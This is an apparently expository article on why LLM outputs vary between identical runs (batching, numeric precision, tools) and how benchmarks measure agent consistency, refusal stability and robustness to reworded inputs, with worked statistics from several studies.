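A model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, but this doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs of the same request. Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) add the results from its many parallel cores in whatever order they finish, but the calculation that produces a model's output typically contains none of these operations. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, for example, gives exactly the same result every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, argues that the common explanation, which attributes the differences to finishing order, is mostly wrong. It quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues'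 paper as an example of that explanation.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests in which results were identical to the last bit whenever the inputs, GPU model, software versions, number format and method of splitting the model across GPUs stayed the same.

### Other users' requests

Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a row of four values, which could be, for example, 1, 0.001, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16. If a request is alone, the GPU splits the row between two cores to keep both busy. One core adds 1 and 0.001, which rounds to 1, and the other adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 to get 0.0043. The sum of these two results rounds to 1.0078125. If four requests arrive together, each core has whole rows to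 work on and adds the values from left to right. Each partial sum then rounds to 1, so the total is 1.

The text of other users' requests does not affect the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the load on the server varies from moment to moment. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying outputs at temperature 0, and says the problem is not limited to GPUs.

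To measure the effect, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so a grader checking his birthplace would have passed every answer.

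Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often load changes a model's answer and not just its wording. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a tester who looked only at average accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

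### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Horace He's remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets exactly the same result whatever the size of its batch. The GPU programs that do the additions, called kernels, have to add the numbers in one fixed order even when another would be faster. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU, generating 1,000 short sequences took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. The post says that its kernels had not been optimised much. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on this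 work.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown in SGLang's deterministic mode. With eleven requests in progress, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, even when only one request needed to be repeatable. Their alternative generates text in the fast, variable way and then recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests need no correction, and the system checks only those that need to be repeatable.

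Other groups have reduced the slowdown in different ways. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. In one of their tests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with their method. Xin and colleagues fix the choice of kernels in advance for the expected traffic. They report a delay per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. The developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. These groups measured their own systems on different models and hardware, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they do suggest that the slowdown is becoming a weaker reason to accept this variation.

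However, Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share each calculation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, remove the dependence on the number of GPUs by also fixing the order of addition across them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses differences between types of GPU by using only operations whose rounding follows an international standard. A tester who rents access to a model usually cannot control any of these conditions.

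### Number formats and near ties

At temperature 0, a rounding error changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest score, which happens when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead.

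More precise formats make such reversals rarer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, produced different texts across configurations for more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics set, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, which partly explains the large BF16 figure.

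FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it. This method used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing texts below 3.4%.

They also argue, on weaker evidence, that low precision adds variance to tests at temperatures above 0, on top of the intended randomness. On AIME, the same model's average over 16 sampled runs varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.4) than in FP32 (0.7). Ordinary sampling could produce variation of this size. If σ_w², the within-task variance, is 0.1, the standard error from 16 runs on 30 problems is √(0.1/480), or 1.4 points. Rounding probably changes which outputs are sampled without making them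 more varied. If so, averaging over many seeds already largely accounts for its effect.

### Changing models, tools and timing

A provider may also replace a hosted model or change its settings while keeping the same name. Runs from before and after the change are then runs of two different systems. A tester comparing two agents should therefore alternate between them over the same period, instead of testing one this week and the other next week.

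Agents have further sources of variation because they interact with systems outside the model. A web search may return different pages an hour later. A slow network may cause a tool to time out in one run but not another, and the agent may then retry, choose another tool or give up. If two tools run at the same time, their results may arrive in either order. Anything a tool returns becomes part of the model's next input, so these differences would affect even a deterministic model.

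*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two sources. The study used ten simulated tools, such as calendar, email and weather tools, that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs must have come from the model. The tester can then swap in the real tools to see how much variation they add.

### How one token becomes a different solution

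A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so one changed token alters the scores of every token that follows. Longer outputs also have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing between two runs, the runs would stay identical for 1,000 tokens 37% of the time and would almost never stay identical for 10,000.

Gond and colleagues compared responses that a model generated one at a time with its responses to the same requests under load. The two typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they shared almost no further stretches of text. This overstates how far the responses diverge, because the comparison goes position by position and a single inserted word shifts everything after it. Differences in text also need not change the final answer. Xin and colleagues found a changed answer in only 33 of the 790 problems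 where the text changed.

A changed token matters more for agents because it can lead to a different action. Bjarnason and colleagues studied coding agents that repair real software bugs, and recorded where two runs of the same task first differed. For the model DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold, the median position was token 5 at its usual temperature of 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the split, but it still came within roughly the first 1% of the run.

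In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B was asked at temperature 0 to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, steps through pages of results. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

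One pair of runs can't show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. The runs had many later chances to diverge, and the first agent had found the right file. A better test would restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates. If both rates were about 50%, the early split would be only the first visible difference between the runs, and their outcomes would have depended on later choices.

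### What determinism would buy

A deterministic system lets an engineer replay a failure exactly, find its cause and check the repair. It also lets an outsider rerun a request to confirm that the provider produced the claimed output. Developers of agents can get some of this reproducibility by constraining the scaffold instead of the arithmetic. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a scaffold that rejects any plan that doesn't fit a required format and requests another before the model may use a tool. Measured reproducibility became perfect in all four test conditions. Task success improved as a side effect, but reproducibility doesn't guarantee this, since an agent that cancels every booking would also be perfectly reproducible.

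A fixed seed can also hide unreliability. Suppose the airline agent handles the uninsured economy ticket correctly in 60% of runs, and the airline then makes its system deterministic with one fixed seed. The customer's original message now produces the same conversation every time. There is a 60% chance that this conversation is correct, and if it is, the tester sees five passes out of five and an outcome consistency of 1. But those five runs are one observation repeated. A customer who adds "please" sends a different input, which changes the scores and may lead to a cancellation. If small changes of wording act like fresh draws, about 40% of such customers will still get the wrong result. The results now vary between inputs instead of between runs, so only a test with changed wording will find the variation.

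Temperature 0 has the same problem, and it may also change how well the agent performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved significantly fewer tasks at 0 than at its usual temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general, because a single greedy path hides both what a model can do and how it fails. This is a good objection to testing one path, but a deterministic system can still run with many seeds. The runs together estimate the 60% success rate, and if the tester records each seed, an engineer can replay any failure.

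## Experiments that repeat identical runs

Pass@k comes from tests of code generation, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench. Larger experiments with repeated runs have since covered coding, web research, customer service and refusals of harmful requests. All found that results varied between runs, but how large the variation looks depends a good deal on the measure.

### Ten sweeps of a coding benchmark

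SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported issue, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on it: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained on it. They used the temperature that each model's developer recommends, and then temperature 0.

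The researchers ran ten sweeps of each of the twelve configurations, with every task run once per sweep, for 60,000 runs in total. The table shows each configuration's average accuracy, in percent, and the standard deviation between sweeps.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
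| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most papers report a single sweep, which here could have given any score between the best and the worst. The gap tends to grow with the number of sweeps. Ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average and a hundred span about five, so the standard deviation is better for comparison with other experiments.

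Temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by about a third in nano-agent and by more than two fifths in R2E-Gym. The standard deviation of scores rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. Ten sweeps give a standard deviation that is accurate only to within about a quarter either way, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, and no evidence that it makes them more stable.

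The retry measures show how much an agent's success depends on chance. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If every task always passed or always failed, both would be 34.4%. The agent's results fall between these two cases because it solves some tasks reliably, never solves many others, and solves a large group on some runs but not others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

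Retries helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where five attempts raised the success rate by 24.9 points, to about 60%. That is still slightly less than the same model achieved in one attempt in nano-agent. (The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases. It is the gap between pass@1 and pass@5; DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 and pass@5 are already 37.4 points apart.)

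### The spread that theory predicts

For a fixed set of n tasks, the standard deviation between sweeps should be √(σ_w²/n), where σ_w² is the average within-task variance. If σ_w² is 0.1, the predicted standard deviation for 500 tasks is 1.4 points. The median of the twelve measured values is 1.5 points.

The figure of 0.1 can be estimated from the retry measures instead of guessed. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The sample variance of a mixed task is 0.2 if the runs split four to one and 0.3 if they split three to two. So σ_w² lies between 0.374 × 0.2 = 0.075 and 0.374 × 0.3 = 0.112, which predicts a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The measured value was 1.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in nano-agent predicts between 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the measured value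 was 1.1.

This agreement suggests that nearly all of the variation comes from independent chance on each task, rather than from conditions that affect a whole sweep, such as an overloaded server. It also means that a tester can predict the spread by running two sweeps instead of ten and counting the tasks whose results differ.

The spread must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent that solves 95% of the 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or 1.0 point. The models in this experiment solved between 16% and 64%, so their spread is probably larger than that of the strongest current agents on the same benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a separate experiment on SWE-bench Verified with a median spread of 1.2 points.

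Even a spread of 1.5 points makes small improvements hard to see. The difference between two single sweeps has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so two sweeps of the very same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. To detect a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a tester needs about

sweeps per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

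where σ is the standard deviation between sweeps. With σ at 1.5 points, that comes to 9 sweeps for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. The second figure means 18,000 runs for each agent. One sweep each is enough for a difference of ten points.

All this concerns accuracy on these 500 tasks, and even 36 sweeps can't show whether an agent is better at fixing software in general.

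### Sixty-four runs per question

Mustahsan and colleagues used far more repeats, running all 165 questions in the public part of GAIA 64 times each on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The table shows accuracy and intraclass correlation (ICC) at each level of difficulty. The last column is the chance that two runs of the same question give different outcomes, calculated from their published variances.

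| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level, but its runs agree more often only at Level 1. The two models are about equal at Level 2, and GPT-5 is much less predictable at Level 3 because it appears to have some chance of correctly answering many questions that GPT-4o almost always gets wrong. This is an improvement, but anyone who uses GPT-5 for such questions will see more inconsistency than with GPT-4o.

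The second benchmark was FRAMES, whose questions require an agent to combine facts from several documents. The researchers drew 50 of its 824 questions at random and tested eight set-ups. GPT-5 with search was the most accurate (77.3%) but had the lowest ICC (0.496), while GPT-4o with search had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.735. They conclude that GPT-5 was the less stable of the two, and on this benchmark the disagreement rates support that conclusion (18% for GPT-5 and about 13% for GPT-4o). But Qwen3-235B was the least stable model in the table, with runs that disagreed 21% of the time, even though its ICC of 0.617 was higher than GPT-5's. Most of the questions were easy for GPT-5, which left little variance between tasks and lowered its ICC.

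On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.745, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an ICC of 0.756 and much lower accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that better performance brings unpredictability, but a difference of 0.011 is too small to support that. For both models, about 12% of pairs of runs disagreed.

The FRAMES experiment also shows that accuracy estimates are less precise when runs are spent repeating questions instead of adding new ones. It took 3,200 runs per model, yet the 95% interval for GPT-5's accuracy is 68.9% to 85.8%. Running 800 questions four times each would have taken the same number of runs and produced an interval less than five points wide.

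The paper recommends estimating the ICC from 8 to 16 runs per question for the easier GAIA levels and about 32 for Level 3, because the estimates keep falling until then. GPT-4o's ICC on Level 2, for example, was 0.706 with two runs, 0.689 with four, 0.675 with eight and 0.662 with all 64. Given the bias in the paper's estimator, the expected values for two, four and eight runs are 0.71, 0.69 and 0.67. Almost all of the fall is therefore bias, and the recommendations mostly reflect how many runs are needed to make that bias small. A tester who uses the standard estimator could use far fewer runs. The remaining error is due to chance, and extra runs would do little to reduce it at Level 3, which has only 26 questions.

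Time limits and inconsistent grading may account for part of the measured inconsistency. The researchers counted any run longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow search could turn a pass into a failure. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers, and nobody checked whether it would grade the same answer the same way twice. The researchers expect inconsistent grading to have a minimal effect, which is plausible for short factual answers.

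### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues covered more models with fewer repeats. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the same 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. They used one scaffold per benchmark and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to 0 where they could. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these ran on their providers' defaults.

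The paper shows consistency scores for individual models only in charts, but the study's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists numbers for all 15 agents, apparently averaged over the two benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Using only five runs inflates these scores. The corrected score is (5 × score − 1)/4, and the chance that two runs disagree is (1 − corrected score)/2.

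The four most accurate agents solve 75% to 80% of tasks, and at that accuracy their scores of 0.81 to 0.87 mean that two runs disagree 8% to 12% of the time. For ten of the other eleven agents, two runs disagree 17% to 28% of the time. Even the best agents would therefore treat two identical customers differently in roughly one case in ten.

Agents were also more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. On the tracker, every agent scores higher for action types, by 0.09 to 0.19. The direction of this gap follows from the formulas. When two runs use different mixes of actions, turning one sequence into the other requires at least as large a share of edits, so the order score falls at least as much as the type score. A change of order alone lowers only the order score. The size of the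 gap could still be informative, for instance if a new scaffold narrowed it.

Resource consistency, calculated from successful runs only, was lower on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that searches the open web may find the answer on the first page it opens or only after opening dozens. For most models, costs also became less predictable on harder questions. The Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on these questions, which someone with a fixed budget would have to plan for.

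Surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Another possible explanation is that weak agents fail consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than every agent except the top four. The lowest consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent that solves 50%. An agent with 17% accuracy can't score below (2 × 0.17 − 1)² = 0.44, whereas one with 50% accuracy could score 0. Rabanser and colleagues offer consistent failure as an explanation for a related result, that some models become more consistent as GAIA questions get harder.

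The temperature rule may also account for some of the extra variation in larger models. The smaller models without reasoning picked the most probable token at each step, while the reasoning models probably sampled at random. Comparing smaller and larger models at the same temperature, on tasks where their success rates are similar, would show how much of the extra variation remains.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

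Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that models released over 24 months became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final version of the study and reports that the pattern holds. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no newer models, so the trend data end in May 2026.

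Overall reliability here is the unweighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on the tracker.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
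| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The equal weighting strongly affects the overall gain, because predictability rose by 0.38 and consistency by only 0.05. Robustness, which makes up a third of the index, was already at 0.92 for the weakest agent and had almost no room to improve, so the average was bound to look flat on a chart beside accuracy. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score each measure covered. From the weakest agent to the strongest, accuracy closed 76% of that distance and overall reliability closed 52%, so reliability still lags, but by much less.

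The index is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. Predictability is mainly responsible, with a correlation of 0.93. It is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence on every task, whatever happens. With accuracy a, its predictability is

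1 − (a × 0.1² + (1 − a) × 0.9²) = 0.19 + 0.8a

The predictability score is 0.33 at 17% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%. It rises this much even though the agent is no better at predicting when it will fail.

An outside review of the preprint, posted on the website PREreview, had raised the possibility that the metrics overlap, which would make the index count the same property twice. It also criticized the preprint for giving users no guidance on choosing weights. In the tracker's data, the correlation between consistency and predictability is a moderate 0.42, so the overlap with accuracy is the bigger problem. But that overlap biases the index against the preprint's claim, because it makes reliability follow accuracy more closely than it otherwise would. Dropping predictability from the index would make the lag look larger.

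With only five runs per task, the bias in outcome consistency shrinks the measured differences between agents by a fifth, so improvements look smaller than they are. Researchers at Princeton University defend the formula by arguing that it should describe the runs that took place, not a hypothetical population of runs. That is a coherent choice for a summary, but a customer wants to know about the next run. Five runs also leave the scores noisy. If the runs agree on 60% of tasks, split four to one on 20% and three to two on the rest, the score is 0.68, with a standard error of 0.03 on 165 tasks and 0.08 on 26. Most differences between neighbouring models on τ-bench are too small to distinguish from this noise.

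Appendix B of the paper responds to the objection that models will become reliable on their own once they are capable enough. It argues that this is true only near perfect accuracy, and the tracker's data support that argument. Three agents with accuracies between 50% and 53% have outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, which means that their runs disagree about 28%, 21% and 17% of the time. The gap between the highest and lowest consistency is probably too large to be noise.

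The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. They reply that users can reweight the dimensions or leave some out. This is sensible, but it means the overall trend has no single correct slope. Reliability does lag behind accuracy on this index, but the size of the gap depends on how one builds the index. The claim is best supported for consistency, where two runs of the best agents still contradict each other about one time in ten.

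### Refusals of harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence, and most safety benchmarks send each request once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested whether models give the same refusals when requests are repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

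Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 answers. That figure mixes two effects, since some labels changed because the temperature did. The results for seeds alone are a better measure of repeatability:

| Model | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 0 | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
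| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen 3 8B refused the most requests overall (92.5%) but was the least repeatable of the four models at temperature 0.

These percentages should be discounted somewhat, because a request counts as mixed even if only one answer in five moves from refusal to a partial answer with warnings, which is far from full compliance. More seeds would also raise the percentages. The instability is concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Nearly 90% of those 112 requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The figure was 22% for requests about hacking and zero for the 15 about self-harm. Most of the instability seems to concern whether copying song lyrics is harmful at all.

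Grading is also inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests had mixed labels across their 20 answers with one judge model and 27% with another. Larsen attributes at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 mixed requests at temperature 0 to the judge alone. Labelling noise can account for a much larger share of apparent changes when real changes are rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether refusals change when a server groups requests into different batches. It found 63 apparent changes, but closer review left 17 genuine ones, about 0.16% of the full set.

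Larsen also finds that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matches the verdict from all the samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is a reasonable standard for a benchmark that reports an average refusal rate, but a poor one for deciding whether a model is safe. If a model refuses a request 19 times in 20, the overall verdict is "refuses", but someone who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

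### Rare failures and other inputs

Five runs of a task can reveal that an agent is erratic but are too few to establish that it is dependable. If an agent fails a task in 1% of runs, five runs will all succeed 95% of the time, and a tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. After n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n once n is large, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on one request takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

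Pooling runs from many tasks gives a tighter limit on the average failure rate, but the average can hide one bad task. If one of 90 tasks fails 5% of the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is under 0.06%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a testing method from electronics, where engineers heat components to make faults appear sooner. The adapted method runs the same prompts many times and raises the model's temperature setting to provoke failures. On about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, models with similar scores from three runs per prompt had substantially different failure rates when each prompt was run more times.

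The deeper sampling is useful, but the comparison with heat is weaker. An engineer who tests a component at high temperature has a physical model for converting the result to normal use. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, and raising the temperature may not even make failures more common. In Larsen's data, full compliance with harmful requests was rarest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers had become less coherent. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so a higher temperature could raise the measured failure rate while making the model less likely to give usable help with a crime. Reports should therefore quote a failure rate only for the temperature at which it was measured.

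Repeating an identical run, however many times, does not show how the result would change under different conditions. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% across ten sweeps in nano-agent (5,000 runs), with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but the same model scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Larsen sent each harmful request only in its original wording, so a model that refused a request all 20 times might still comply with a paraphrase.

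## Experiments that change the input but not the task

A perturbation can change the user's message, the instructions around it or the results that tools return. The table lists the common types, with examples for the airline agent.

| Perturbation | Example | How it can change the task by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "plese cancle my booking" | The error falls in a name or a booking number |
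| Format | The airline's policy as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph | The new format demands something extra of the answer |
| Paraphrase | "Take me off the flight" | The rewording adds or drops a fact |
| Translation | The same request in Spanish | The translation contains a mistake |
| Changed names or numbers | Another customer, who booked two days earlier | The correct result changes and the tester doesn't update it |
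| Renamed tool fields | "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" | The tool no longer accepts the agent's calls |
| Injected tool faults | The reservation lookup times out | The agent never gets information it needs |

Researchers have mostly written their own perturbations, so "adding typing errors" can mean different things in two studies. One attempt to standardise them is *perturber* (2026), a software service with 68 named text perturbations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts perturbations into seven families and grades each at five levels of intensity, for instance by adding increasing amounts of irrelevant text to a problem. It also states how a stable system should behave under each family. For example, its answer should stay the same as irrelevant text is added.

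### Testing without a reference answer

A tester can check whether two answers agree without knowing the correct one. In metamorphic testing, software engineers change an input in a known way and check whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program returns the same value for 0.7 and for π − 0.7. If the values differ, at least one is wrong.

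For most perturbations, the original and perturbed inputs should produce equal outputs, but some call for a different relation. An agent that quotes fares should quote two adults twice the price of one adult on the same fare. A model that forecasts events should give an event at least as high a probability of happening by 2030 as by 2028. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act, includes monotonicity checks on forecasts.

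Some relations require the output to change. The agent that cancels every booking would pass any test that requires equal outputs, because it does the same thing whatever the customer writes. It would fail a test that adds insurance and an illness to an economy booking and requires the decision to change from refusal to cancellation. *COMPL-AI Framework* includes a test of this kind, which uses film reviews edited to change their meaning.

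A system can satisfy a relation and still be wrong both times, so metamorphic testing supplements reference answers where they exist. A sine program that breaks the relation once has a bug, but an agent that refuses in three runs out of five may break it by chance. For language models, the tester therefore has to compare rates of success or refusal instead of single outputs.

### Four measures on one example

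When reference answers exist, testers use several measures of how much a perturbation matters. The example below has five tasks, each in its original wording and in three variants. We assume the system is deterministic, so that chance doesn't affect the results.

| Task | Original | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
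| 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

- The robustness ratio is accuracy under perturbation divided by baseline accuracy, usually capped at 1. The variants average 60%, so the ratio is 60/60 = 1.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share of tasks that pass under every wording. Only task 1 does, so it is 20%.
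- Spread is the accuracy on the best variant minus the accuracy on the worst, here 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.
- The flip rate is the share of variant results that differ from the original result on the same task. Four of the fifteen do, so it is 27%.

Rewording changed the outcome on three of the five tasks, but the ratio doesn't show this because the gains and losses cancelled out. Gains and losses often cancel at least partly in real data too. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found signs that perturbations both raised and lowered performance. It reports an effect size with a confidence interval in two versions, one that keeps the direction of each change and one that ignores it.

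The ratio also depends on when the tester applies the cap. If the tester caps each variant's ratio before averaging, the three values are 1, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.89. "Worst case" is also ambiguous, because some researchers use it to mean the accuracy on the single worst variant, which is 40% here. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, reports the drop from the baseline to the worst variant (20 points here) along with the spread.

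A company that only cares about its average level of service can use the ratio, but one that has promised to treat customers in the same position alike needs the flip rate or worst-case accuracy.

### How noise passes for fragility

Real agents are rarely deterministic, and run-to-run variation distorts all four measures. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 26 tasks, whatever the wording. A tester runs every task once in its original form and once reworded. Each version should average 15.6 passes, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The agent will do worse on the reworded tasks about 44% of the time, which gives a ratio below 1. When it does better on them, the cap sets the ratio to 1, so these results can't offset the lower ones. The capped ratio therefore averages about 0.92 even though the rewording had no effect.

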